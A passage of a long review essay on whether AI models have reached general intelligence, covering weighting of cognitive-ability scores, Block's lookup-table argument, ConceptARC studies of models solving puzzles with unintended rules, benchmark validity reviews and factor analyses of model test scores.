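| Long-term memory storage | Recalling an address the user gave earlier in the day | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Listing uses for a pencil; not inventing facts | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Telling which flat shape folds into a cube | 0% | 4% |
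| Auditory processing | Transcribing speech, repeating a rhythm | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Reacting, reading and comparing quickly | 3% | 3% |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

Hendrycks and colleagues specify kinds of tasks rather than a fixed dataset, and a person judges whether a model can do them, using the best tests available at the time. They chose this approach because a model can do well on a particular dataset without being able to do the task it is meant to test. The drawback is that two graders may arrive at different totals.

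The table largely explains why one group said "not yet" in October 2025 and another said "yes" in February 2026. Newer models had come out in between, but the two groups differed more in what they counted. GPT-5 scores 36 of 40 points on the four abilities at the top of the table, which are close to the ones Chen and colleagues stress. It scores 21 of 60 on the other six, which cover memory, perception and speed. GPT-5 therefore looks close to general intelligence when judged mainly on knowledge and reasoning, but much less so when every ability has the same weight, because it lacks most of the memory abilities.

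Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weights would be reasonable. If the top four abilities counted for 80% of the total instead of 40%, GPT-5 would score 79% instead of 57%. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) notes that Hendrycks and colleagues also left out six physical or sensory abilities, including smell, touch and movement, from a standard list of sixteen. Aguilera Briones considers it a strength that the basic list comes from a theory that people making claims about AGI cannot revise to suit themselves, but points out that researchers still choose the weights, how to adapt human tests to machines and how to add up the results. The 57% is therefore a useful summary of GPT-5's profile but a poor guide to how far away AGI was.

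It also describes an old model. Epoch AI's *GPT-5* ranks it 71st of the 242 models the organization tracks, though it was first when it came out. The official page for Hendrycks and colleagues' definition gives totals only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so there is no comparable figure for a model like GPT-6 Astra. Astra's results on other tests cannot be converted into one. AGI Society lists 97.6% on a test of very hard mathematics and 41.4% on one of automation tasks, but the tests differ in difficulty, and neither score shows how a well-educated adult would do.

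The nearest thing to an update is a forecast in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025). Khoja and Hiscott reviewed the points GPT-5 had lost and judged that ordinary engineering could recover nearly all of them. Some of the lost reasoning points seemed to come from weak visual perception, since top models scored 15 to 40 points higher on a visual IQ test when they were given the puzzles as text. Only long-term memory seemed to need a breakthrough, because the models stopped learning after training. Adam Khoja, who had also worked on the definition, gave a 50% chance that a company would publicly release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. He later added a note saying that newer models had made him more confident in this forecast.

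### From "intelligent" to "almost all cognitive tasks"

Several philosophers suspect that the *Nature* argument works only because it changes the meaning of "general intelligence" partway through. Daniel Story pointed out on Daily Nous that the authors first define general intelligence by what humans can do. When critics reply that humans also move and handle things, the authors call this an anthropocentric bias, although their own definition was anthropocentric. Story wrote that the alien on the radio may well be intelligent, but it would not have AGI as they had defined it, because it lacks core human abilities such as motor control.

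*Turing cycles*, a blog post about the commentary, finds a similar slip between "general intelligence" and "AGI", a term many people use almost interchangeably with superintelligence. The post describes human-level intelligence as several intertwined abilities, so its answer to the commentary's title question is yes in one sense and no in another. A reader of Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* complained that the commentary seemed to lower its standard when convenient. It does not expect a model to match both number theorists at number theory and physicists at physics, since no single person does both, but the reader objected that a model has far more data, memory and energy than any person.

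The best reply to Story is that the definition concerns *cognitive* tasks, and moving one's arms is not one. The restriction is common, and nobody invented it to rescue the argument. Morris and colleagues do not require physical tasks for AGI, and Hendrycks and colleagues leave out motor skills because they want to measure the mind and not the body. With this restriction, the authors do not need to accuse anyone of bias.

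But restricting the claim to cognitive tasks does not exclude remembering last week's conversation or seeing which shape folds into a cube, which are both cognitive tasks that people do all the time. A defender has to say either that current models can do them, which is a matter for testing, or that a system can be generally intelligent without them. Chen and colleagues seem inclined to the second answer. According to a passage a reader quotes at Leiter Reports, they work from real and imagined cases, "from Einstein to aliens to oracles", rather than stipulating a definition. That is a legitimate way to explore a concept, and it supports the conclusion that language models have something that deserves to be called general intelligence. But it does not show that they can do almost everything a human mind can do, and readers who took "AGI" to mean this were right to want more evidence.

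### How much the weakest ability counts

Even people who agree on a list of abilities have to decide whether strength in one can make up for weakness in another. An average assumes that it can. Fourati thinks this is wrong for general intelligence, because abilities depend on each other: reasoning needs working memory, for example, and learning needs memory that lasts. He proposes a family of averages with an adjustable exponent p. For n abilities with scores s₁ to sₙ, the total is:

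AGIₚ = [ (s₁ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n ]^(1/p)

With p = 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores pull the result down more. At p = 0, where the formula is replaced by its limit, it gives the geometric mean, and at p = −1 it gives the harmonic mean. A system that scores 90 on one ability and 10 on another gets 50 at p = 1, 30 at p = 0 and 18 at p = −1, while a system that scores 50 on both gets 50 each time.

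Fourati uses a total score of 58% for GPT-5, one percentage point above the published figure. On his measure, the score falls to 16% at p = 0 and to zero at p = −1. Averaged over p from −1 to 1, it is 24%, compared with 7% for GPT-4.

The drop comes mostly from one score, the zero for long-term memory storage. A true zero would make the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces it with a tiny positive number, and the result depends heavily on which number he picks. If he had chosen one a hundred times larger, still far too small to matter in practice, the 16% would have become about 25%. Raising the memory score to 30%, as he does for an imaginary successor, adds three points to the ordinary average but lifts the geometric mean to about 55%. Fourati also notes that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, which were between about 10% and 18%. But his average and the ARC-AGI-2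 results measure different things, so their closeness is weak evidence that his measure is the right one.

His basic objection still holds despite these problems, and Hendrycks and colleagues largely accept it. They warn that a system with a total score of 90% but zero for long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile along with the total. They also distrust workarounds, which they call "capability contortions". For example, a model that cannot store new memories can reread a long record of earlier work each time, but this takes a lot of computation and fails when a task takes weeks.

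A defender of broad performance can say that a workaround is fine if it gets the task done. People with bad memories keep notes, and nobody thinks them less intelligent for it. David Duffy, on Daily Nous, compared language models to patients with neurological disorders, including Korsakoff's syndrome, which damages memory, and doubted that even such severe deficits stop someone from being generally intelligent. He seems right about the patients, but a person who can't form new memories can't do most jobs or live alone, however well they reason. A system's weakest ability therefore matters less to whether it is intelligent than to whether it can do almost everything people do. Employers and governments have more reason to care about the second question.

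Google DeepMind has since moved towards assessing each ability separately. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, which shares three authors with the "Levels" paper, lists ten faculties, including attention, learning, social cognition and metacognition (the ability to monitor one's own thinking), and gives no overall score. Under this scheme, a system that falls below the human median on even one faculty has a significant weakness and will probably struggle with some real tasks. Such a system could have passed under the "Levels" rule, which was based on performance across most tasks. Nobody can yet apply the stricter standard in full, because several of the faculties, including learning, lack good tests.

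Where tests do exist, the remaining weaknesses are narrower than GPT-5's were. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The best five models got 96 to 98% right on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to answer a question and its close variants correctly every time. Across all the models, 73% of the wrong answers were failures of visual perception, and longer reasoning helped much less there than it did with text. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales had predicted something similar when Astra came out, saying in Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here* that he would eat his hat if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old could do and Astra could not. A few such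 failures are tolerable under a standard of "almost all" tasks, but they could disqualify a model under one that requires every faculty to reach the human median, if they pull its visual perception as a whole below that level.

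## The view that it matters how the answer is produced

Many philosophers and cognitive scientists want to know how a system produces its answers, as well as how wide a range of tasks it can do, because it can give right answers without the ability a person would need to find them. The best-known argument for this view concerns an imaginary machine that holds a sensible conversation by looking up every reply.

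### Block's conversation machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described how such a machine could work. English has a limited number of words, so the number of conversations that anyone could type in an hour is enormous but finite. Block imagines programmers who list every conversation in which the second speaker always answers sensibly, and store the list on tape. When a judge types a sentence A, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. If the judge answers with C, the machine looks for conversations that begin with A, B and C, and types the fourth sentence of one of them.

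This machine could pass an hour-long Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and must tell which is which. Yet Block thinks it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, the credit belongs to the programmer who thought of the pun. He thinks a machine that could learn and solve problems by itself would have its own intelligence, even if people designed it, just as children raised by their parents have theirs.

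Block was attacking the definition of intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says. A single possible counterexample refutes a definition, so he did not need to show that the machine was practical. It almost certainly isn't, since on one rough estimate he discusses, the list would contain 10^1500 conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe.

Block's argument also does not require machines to think as people do. He says it would be chauvinism to call friendly Martians unintelligent because their mental processes turned out to be quite different from ours. He rules out only some kinds of process, such as very simple operations on a huge memory, and admits that he cannot say exactly what intelligence requires. Legg and Hutter, by contrast, would accept even a giant lookup table as intelligent. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block,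 argues that Block's machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes.

If Block is right, intelligent behaviour does not guarantee intelligence, but it may still be good evidence of it. The list of replies would be so large that a real machine that answered sensibly for an hour would have to work in some other way, which strengthens the case for relying on behaviour. The philosopher Daniel Dennett therefore suggested adding a condition to the definition, that the machine must avoid a search that grows exponentially with the length of the task. Block replied that adding this condition concedes his point, since it is about how the machine works. He also thought that a much smaller stock of replies, combined with a few simple tricks, might do as well as most people, who get bored and lose track in a long test. So with a real machine, it matters whether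 something simpler than intelligence could produce the same behaviour.

### Whether a system's origin is relevant

Chen and colleagues propose that we judge machines by their behaviour, as we judge each other. Tim Maudlin objected on Daily Nous that we also use other information when we judge people, since we know that they are human and usually that they are not reading the answers off a phone. He compares this to a shopper looking at an apple. In an ordinary grocery, a glance is enough to tell that the apple grew on a tree, but it is not enough if the shopper knows that many people have been making convincing fakes. Maudlin concludes that considering a machine's origin is a proper use of the evidence and "not a 'bias'".

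His point can be put in terms of probability:

odds of intelligence after seeing the behaviour = odds before × P(behaviour if intelligent) / P(behaviour if not intelligent)

When a person solves a hard new problem without help, hardly anything except intelligence would explain it. A language model has learned from a vast amount of text written by intelligent people, which gives it another possible way to produce a good answer. The same answer is therefore weaker evidence of intelligence in a model than in a person.

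This is a good reply to the charge of bias, but the other side can answer it. A shopper who suspects a fake can cut the apple open, and a researcher who suspects imitation can set tasks on which imitation would fail. If the model keeps succeeding, the last probability in the formula falls again. When another commenter asked Maudlin whether any performance could convince him, he said no, because of the look-up table. But the table shows only that behaviour cannot prove intelligence beyond all doubt, which is also true of our evidence about other people. Maudlin added that an unintelligent system with good outputs need not be bigger than the universe, and offered language models as proof. That assumes language models are unintelligent, which is what the argument was supposed to show.

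Information about how a model works may also count in its favour. The philosopher Cameron Buckner, commenting on Leiter Reports, thinks it is very strained to explain some research findings by the common claim that language models merely interpolate between examples they have seen. These findings include models that pick up a new pattern from the prompt, and circuits inside the network that carry out identifiable steps.

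This evidence also bears on Alfredo Vannacci's letter to *Nature*, *AI and the human mind* (2026), which objects that Chen and colleagues treat people and language models as equally mysterious black boxes. Vannacci argues that we do not fully understand how human minds work, but we do know that a model works by predicting tokens (words or parts of words), and that this explains its behaviour without any appeal to intelligence. To establish AGI, he would want evidence that the known mechanism could not fully account for what the system does. A machine that its designers understood completely could never meet that standard, however capable it was. Prediction also describes only the model's task. Knowing that a network predicts text does not reveal what it has learned to compute in order to predict it well.

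Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, argues that it is circular to treat text that looks like the work of a thinking person as a sign of thought, because companies design language models to produce such text. This objection is narrower and harder to answer. It has most force for conversation and least for tasks whose results anyone can check. Salvaggio accepts that a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to distinguish from one that can.

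### The reply by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus raise similar objections from psychology and computer science in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. Their essay is the long version of a letter that *Nature* published in February 2026, *Statistical approximation is not general intelligence*. They argue that Chen and colleagues have confused success on tests with general intelligence. The two can differ, they say, because different processes can produce similar outputs and because developers can game tests.

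They illustrate the first reason with a 1964 experiment in which pigeons learned to tell photographs that showed people from photographs that didn't. The birds could also sort photographs they had never seen, but this does not show that they could reason about people or use the distinction for anything else.

*Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (Roitblat, 2025) includes a puzzle that shows why the process can matter in practice. Two opposite corners are cut off a chequered board of 64 squares, and the task is to decide whether 31 dominoes, each the size of two squares, can cover the remaining 62. One program might try every arrangement and find that none works. Another might use the fact that opposite corners have the same colour, so removing them leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, while every domino covers one of each. Both programs would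 correctly answer no. On a much larger board, the first would have to start its search again and might never finish, but the second could answer at once.

Roitblat calls it a logical fallacy to infer from a system's success how the system achieved it. Success does not prove which method the system used, but it can still be good evidence if the test includes cases, such as the larger board, where the simpler method would fail.

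Quattrociocchi and colleagues also cite a study in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. The two often gave the same final rating. When the evidence was thin or mixed, however, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgment, while the models gave confident ratings even when told the matter was uncertain. People and models can therefore give the same ratings but judge differently. Because the researchers found this difference in what the models wrote, the study supports recording more behaviour than the final answer, but not distrusting behaviour altogether.

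As for gaming, the essay says developers increasingly train models directly on benchmarks or on synthetic data that closely resemble them. It cites medical tests on which models still answered correctly when key inputs were missing, but gave unstable answers after small changes to the questions. A correct answer without the necessary information strongly suggests that the model used a shortcut.

The essay also lists things that AI could not do in February 2026, some of which are now out of date. It played down models' solutions to problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, partly because some of these problems were obscure rather than deep. That objection does not apply to the Navier–Stokes problem, which OpenAI's system solved seven months later. The claim that models struggle with long-horizon reasoning no longer holds in general, since by late 2026 they often finished software tasks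 that would take a skilled person a day or more. The claim that they can reliably do only a small fraction of the tasks in a typical job relied on studies from 2023, which were already old. The remarks about goals have held up better, because people still choose most of the problems that models work on. The argument that similar outputs can come from different processes does not depend on the date.

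### Right answers from unintended rules

Cognitive scientists distinguish between *performance*, which is what someone does on a test, and *competence*, the ability the test is meant to measure. A student can score above their competence by guessing well, or below it by misreading the questions. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, first posted October 2025) applies this distinction to ARC-type puzzles. Most of the team, including the senior author Melanie Mitchell, work at the Santa Fe Institute.

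The team used ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles that are meant to be easy for people. Each puzzle focuses on one of 16 simple concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "above and below". They tested OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. In some runs the models received the grids as text, with a digit from 0 to 9 for each colour, which is how ARC Prize presents them. In others they received images. In some runs they could also write and execute Python code. For each puzzle, a model had to produce the output grid and state in words the rule it had used.

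The team compared these results with unpublished data from an earlier study, in which people recruited online attempted the same puzzles, shown as images. They got 73% of the grids right. With text and a medium reasoning budget, o3 got 77%, Gemini 66% and Claude 60%. With images and no Python, none of the three models got more than 7%.

The researchers then sorted the stated rules into three classes. In one puzzle, the solver has to remove the top object and the bottom object:

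- *Intended:* Claude's rule was to remove the topmost and bottommost coloured regions and keep those in between.
- *Unintended but correct for the examples:* Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by the number that stands for each colour, and remove the first two.
- *Incorrect:* o3's rule was to remove all the smallest objects, which did not fit every example.

Gemini's rule relied on the order of the colour codes, although the choice of digit for each colour is arbitrary. The rule fitted the examples by coincidence and produced a wrong grid for the new input. In other puzzles, rules of this kind produced the right grid, and a benchmark that checks only the grid would count them as successes.

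When the models worked with text and Python, about 27% of the correct grids from o3 and Gemini came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with 19% for Claude and 7% for people. The human figure is a little too low because the team could not classify the rules for 19% of people's correct grids. Excluding those grids, it is about 9%.

The table compares how often each model produced the right grid with how often it stated the intended rule, whether or not the grid was right. All figures are for runs with Python. For text, the rule totals combine the study's separate percentages for right and wrong grids.

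| Model and format | Right grid | Intended rule |
|---|---|---|
| o3, text | 75.6% | 57.3% |
| Gemini, text | 60.4% | 46.0% |
| Claude, text | 55.0% | 57.5% |
| o3, images | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Gemini, images | 5.8% | 23.5% |
| Claude, images | 6.9% | 14.4% |

In text, o3 was much more accurate than Claude, but the two stated the intended rule about equally often. The digits give a model extra patterns to exploit, and o3 exploited them more. Beger and colleagues conclude that accuracy in text can substantially overstate competence. Their data support this for o3 and Gemini but not for Claude, which often stated the intended rule but produced the wrong grid.

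Given the tasks as images, all three models stated the intended rule more often than they produced the right grid. They often got the grid's size wrong or put an object slightly out of place, and the team found such visual errors in 49 to 77% of the answers it could assess. Because every cell has to be right, the score counted many visual errors as failures of reasoning.

All of this holds only if the stated rules reflect how the models solved the puzzles. The team found that the grid matched the rule in over 90% of cases, which makes the rules useful evidence, but a model could still have found the grid in some other way and then written a rule to fit it. The rules also varied between runs. When the team ran a sample of puzzles three times, only about 55% received the same classification every time. The percentages therefore describe general tendencies better than a model's method on any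 particular puzzle.

### Newer models

The three models in this study are now well behind the leading ones, but researchers have since found similar problems. In a small follow-up, Beger and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 the public ARC puzzles with symbols in place of digits, so that 0 became an exclamation mark and 1 a question mark. This left the logic of the puzzles unchanged, but the model's score fell from about 79% to 65% on ARC-AGI-1, averaged over two runs, and from 23% to 15% on ARC-AGI-2. The team concludes that the model had adapted too closely to the usual format in training, although unfamiliar symbols may also be harder to read.

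*PotARCin*, from the same institute, requires a model to use each puzzle's rule in five other ways: write it as a program, tell valid examples from invalid ones, invent a new example, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from an output to a possible input. Five newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, took this test on the public ARC-AGI-1 training puzzles. They passed all five parts on only 21 to 58% of the puzzles, 25 to 52 percentage points below their scores for producing the right grid. On 50 new puzzles, they passed all five parts 1 to 8% of the time.

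Some of this drop is just arithmetic. A model that passed each part 85% of the time, independently of the others, would pass all five only 44% of the time. It also isn't clear how people would do, because the researchers checked only that at least one colleague could produce the right grid for each new puzzle. It is more telling that models often contradicted their own rule in the other parts, even when they had written it correctly as a program. A person who has understood a rule might slip, but would not be expected to do so often.

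Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, used a program to generate 1,600 new puzzles based on the ConceptARC concepts, with ten test grids for each instead of three. They tested models whose weights anyone can download, which are weaker than the leading commercial ones. The best model got about 63% of the grids right on average, but every model got all ten right on fewer than 24% of the puzzles. Using ten grids makes it much harder for a shortcut to succeed by luck, but it also gives a model that has found the rule ten chances to misapply it.

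### What would settle the matter

A good test for shortcuts includes cases in which the shortcut and the intended rule give different answers. In one ConceptARC puzzle, the solver has to identify the bottom shape in a pile of overlapping ones. Claude instead chose the colour that filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it. This works when the shapes above hide much of the bottom one, and it would have given the right answer on every test grid for that puzzle. A designer who knows about the shortcut can add a case where it fails, such as a solid square with one corner covered by a thin, hollow frame. Shuffling the digits that stand for colours would also expose any rule that depends on their order.

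Researchers can also look at how a model reaches its answer. *Tycho* (2026) reports that the ARC Prize Foundation compared 160 records of models playing ARC-AGI-3 games with strategies that people had written down. Mondorf and colleagues examined activity inside the models and found that puzzles clustered by what the solver has to do to the objects, such as recolour, remove or move them, even when the detailed rules were very different. The models had evidently formed some general categories, but these were mostly not the concepts, such as "inside and outside", around which the benchmark is organized. Clustering also does not prove that a model uses a category to solve the puzzle. To show that, researchers would have to change the relevant activity and see whether the answer changes as predicted.

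Defenders of the models can object that people use shortcuts too. Shortcuts produced 7 to 9% of people's right answers in the ConceptARC study, and *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving* (2026) describes how people misgeneralize rules in similar puzzles. But the human participants in the ConceptARC study saw coloured pictures, which have no digits to exploit, and nobody has tested whether people would use the same shortcuts as the models if they had to work from rows of numbers. Beger and colleagues answer that they are challenging the assumption that a high score shows humanlike reasoning, and that this assumption would be unsafe whatever people did with the numbers. That is a fair defence of their conclusion, but it doesn't settle how much worse than people the models are.

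Not every unhumanlike rule is a shortcut. In one "inside and outside" puzzle, Gemini checked whether a cell was next to an empty area that reached the edge of the grid. The team classed this as an unintended substitute for the concept of containment. But a region is inside a closed shape precisely when no path leads from it to the edge of the grid without crossing the shape, so a mathematician might well prefer Gemini's approach, and Block's Martians might use it too. The rule should count against Gemini only if it fails on new cases that the intended rule gets right.

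## The view that benchmark scores cannot support claims of generality

Some critics think a benchmark could not measure general ability even if its designers removed every shortcut they found, because a benchmark is a finite set of chosen tasks and a claim of generality also covers all the tasks outside that set. These critics may well accept that current models are very capable, but they doubt that scores can show how far the capability extends.

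### The museum of everything

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) takes its title from a Sesame Street picture book in which Grover visits a museum that claims to hold everything in the world. He walks through rooms of oddly sorted objects, then opens a door marked "Everything Else", which leads outside. Raji and colleagues think that benchmarks of "general" ability resemble this museum because they cover only a small part of the world.

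They apply the comparison to two benchmarks that researchers treated as measures of general progress. ImageNet, the photograph collection, was used to represent visual recognition as a whole. The competition version has 1,000 categories, more than a hundred of them dog breeds. GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation) combined nine language tasks, most of them from existing datasets. In one, a program had to decide whether a film review was positive. Nobody had derived the nine tasks from an account of what understanding language involves. Raji and colleagues call such collections "samples of convenience".

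A polling company that questions 1,000 randomly chosen voters can estimate how the whole country will vote, with a margin of error. If it questions people at only one railway station, it cannot calculate that margin, even with 10,000 responses. Similarly, adding more tasks of the same kind to a benchmark does not show how well a system would perform on other kinds of tasks.

Every generalization rests on a finite sample, so a benchmark's finite size does not by itself rule out claims of generality. Chemists can infer the boiling point of water from a few flasks because they have good reason to think one flask of pure water behaves like another. Nobody has a comparable reason to treat language tasks as interchangeable. Someone who judges intelligence by breadth might reply that the ten abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues list at least come from a theory, but that theory is about people,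 and researchers would have to show separately that it holds for machines.

Raji and colleagues criticize claims more modest than AGI, such as the claim that a model understands language in general. Their argument applies at least as strongly to claims of AGI, which are broader. They do not object to benchmarks that compare systems on a well-defined task in a known setting.

### A review of 445 benchmarks

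Four years later, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, examined how the makers of language-model benchmarks justify what they measure. They began with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189. GPT-4o mini then screened out papers on other subjects, leaving 522, and 29 experts kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. For each paper, a reviewer answered 21 questions about what the benchmark was supposed to measure, its tasks, its scoring and the paper's claims.

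| What the authors of the benchmark did | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Defined what they wanted to measure | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence that the benchmark measures it | 53.4% |
| Compared it with other benchmarks of similar things | 35.2% |
| Compared the results with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty | 16.0% |

Almost half of the definitions concerned contested concepts, such as "harmlessness", so only about 41% of all the papers had a definition that experts widely agree on. Convenience samples, meaning data that happened to be available, were the only source of data in 12.3% of papers and part of the data in another 27.0%.

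Bean and colleagues use AIME, an American mathematics competition, as an example. It bans calculators, so its examiners choose numbers that are easy to handle on paper. A model's score on those questions is a poor guide to how it would do on the same problems with large, awkward numbers.

The review makes eight recommendations to people who build benchmarks:

- Define the thing to be measured, and state what the definition leaves out.
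- Control for other skills the tasks require, such as following a strict answer format.
- Choose tasks that represent the whole range, for instance by random sampling.
- Explain the limits of any data taken from older tests.
- Check for contamination and keep some tasks hidden.
- Report the uncertainty of the scores.
- Analyse the errors to see whether models fail for the expected reasons.
- Argue explicitly that the score supports the claim.

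Bean and colleagues apply these to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems. They judge it generally valid as a test of school mathematics, although contamination has probably raised scores over time. They are less satisfied with it as a test of logical reasoning, because solving the problems also requires reading comprehension and arithmetic, and nobody has separated the three.

The percentages are approximate. When two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper. In *The Benchmark Trap*, Branford and Kraft (2026), who study benchmarks as instruments of power, conclude from this review and similar work that many benchmarks are "largely useless". That conclusion is too strong, because a benchmark whose authors never justified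 it may still measure the right thing, though its users have no good grounds for assuming so.

### Why sound studies may not form a chain

Even a well-validated benchmark supports only the first part of an argument for general intelligence. Reynolds argues that support for each of two steps does not guarantee support for the whole argument, and illustrates this with two imaginary studies of legal work. In one, a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when it receives the relevant texts along with the question. In the other, lawyers check memos drafted by an AI research tool and catch 99% of the invented citations. Together, these results would not establish that the checked memos are reliable.

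Suppose, however, that on 20% of requests the tool fails to find a court decision that settles the matter. Neither study could detect this. In the first, the model did not have to search for anything, and in the second, the researchers counted only invented citations, so they would not have counted a missing case. Both percentages can be right even if a fifth of the final memos contain a serious error.

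Two studies can also fit together on paper and still give a wrong prediction. Reynolds writes the required calculation as:

P(Z | B) = Σ P(Z | D = d, B) × P(D = d | B), summed over all draft outcomes d

B is a system's benchmark score, D is the state of its draft memo, and Z is the state of the memo after a lawyer has checked it. The formula requires the success rate of the check at each score. An average rate across all systems is enough only if, for drafts in the same state, the success rate does not depend on the score.

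Suppose two systems each draft 100 memos, which lawyers then review. The system with the higher benchmark score produces 10 defective memos, the other produces 30, and the lawyers catch 34 of the 40, or 85%. The high scorer's defects are mostly missing cases, which are hard to notice, so the lawyers catch only 5 of its 10 defective memos. The low scorer mostly invents citations, and they catch 29 of its 30. That leaves 5 defective memos from the high scorer and 1 from the low scorer, whereas applying the 85% average to both systems would give estimates of 1.5 and 4.5.

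Reynolds's argument about general intelligence draws on the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who pointed out that the same observations always fit several incompatible rules about what comes next. A model that passes tests in law, mathematics, coding and spatial reasoning may have a general ability, or it may be good at tasks that are short, have a familiar format and resemble its training data. Both explanations fit these results, and both would also fit a pass on another short test in a familiar format. A long task in an unfamiliar format could distinguish between them. Reynolds therefore allows that evidence for generality can accumulate, as long as researchers vary the conditions that might matter and claim no more than they have tested.

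*From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (Subasioglu and Subasioglu, 2025), later revised to respond to Chen and colleagues, makes a related objection to the three tiers of evidence in the *Nature* commentary. Each tier can support a claim of general intelligence only if its tests measure what people take them to measure, so adding tiers does not make up for weak tests. The paper adds that a benchmark score depends on both ability and exposure to the material. Nobody thinks an adult unintelligent for failing an exam in a subject they never studied, but when a model fails, we can't tell from the score whether it lacked the ability or had not been exposed to the material.

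Subasioglu and Subasioglu regard this as a flaw in every test of what a system can currently do. It is worst for tests of knowledge, and designers can reduce it by writing new tasks. They also doubt that the tests in the different tiers measure the same property, a question that statistics can help answer.

### A single factor behind many tests

If all benchmarks did measure one underlying ability, it would matter much less that their builders chose the tasks for convenience, since almost any selection would reveal that ability. Psychologists have debated the same possibility for people since 1904. In that year Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed a general factor, g, to account for it. *AI Cartography* (2026) sets out the corresponding model for AI benchmarks, which in simplified form is:

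score = loading × g + remainder

Scores here have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The loading measures how strongly a test depends on g. The remainder covers everything specific to that test, including luck, and the remainders of different tests are unrelated.

Suppose that a mathematics test has a loading of 0.9, a coding test 0.8 and a reading test 0.7. A system whose g is one standard deviation above average should then score about 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. If it actually scores 1.2 in mathematics, its remainder on that test is 0.3. In this model, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings:

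- mathematics and coding: 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72
- mathematics and reading: 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63
- coding and reading: 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56

Researchers see only the correlations and have to calculate the loadings from them. Here 0.72 × 0.63 / 0.56 gives 0.81, the square of the mathematics loading, which is also the share of the variation in mathematics scores that g accounts for. The share is 64% for coding and 49% for reading, so the average across the three tests is about 65%. With only three tests, the model can fit almost any set of positive correlations, so checking the model requires at least four.

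Many studies instead use principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation. For these three tests it would give about 76%, because the sum also captures part of the remainders. Percentages from studies that use different methods are therefore only roughly comparable.

### Thomson's objection

Godfrey Thomson, a critic of Spearman, argued in 1916 that tests can correlate without any common cause. All they need is to draw on overlapping sets of smaller abilities. Imagine nine small skills that are completely unrelated, with each test drawing equally on six of them:

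- mathematics: skills 1 to 6
- coding: skills 4 to 9
- reading: skills 1 to 3 and 7 to 9

No skill contributes to all three of these tests, but any two of them share half their skills, so they correlate at 0.5. An analyst would still find a single factor with a loading of 0.71 on each test, and the first principal component would account for 67% of the variation.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, uses this dispute to distinguish g as a statistical summary from g as a real capacity that causes people to do well. Thomson could accept g as a summary while denying that it is a real capacity. In people, the summary predicts education, health and performance at work, so it is useful whether or not the capacity exists. But correlations between scores cannot establish that the capacity exists.

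### What factor studies of language models found

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023), one of the first such studies, analysed the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks. The tasks had an average correlation of 0.56, and three factors, rather than one, explained the scores best: reasoning, comprehension and the basic skill of predicting text.

Larger studies have mostly found one dominant factor. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), Ilić and Gignac used 591 models and 12 tests and found a general factor that accounted for about 66% of the variation in scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found one that accounted for 75%, using 156 models and 10 benchmarks. In studies of people, the general factor typically accounts for 40 to 60%.

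Ilić and Gignac declined to call their factor artificial general intelligence. Their tests were rather similar, which may have inflated the result, and they thought real general intelligence should also show up in tests of spatial ability. They preferred the term "achievement", meaning what a model has acquired.

A dominant factor also appears when the tests cover a much narrower field. *AGC-Bench* (2026) gave 83 models creativity tests in six domains and found that one factor explained 81.5% of the variation, or 76.8% after controlling for on-the-spot reasoning. This may mean that creativity in models is a single ability, but if almost any collection of tests yields such a factor, finding one is weak evidence about what the tests measure.

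In a study of 56 benchmarks, Desai and colleagues looked at tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal (whether a model turns down harmful requests). Tests with the same answer and scoring format tended to rank models similarly, and sharing a format had about twice as strong an effect as measuring the same concept. Some of the agreement between benchmarks may therefore come from how researchers score them, which is one reason to be suspicious of claims of generality.

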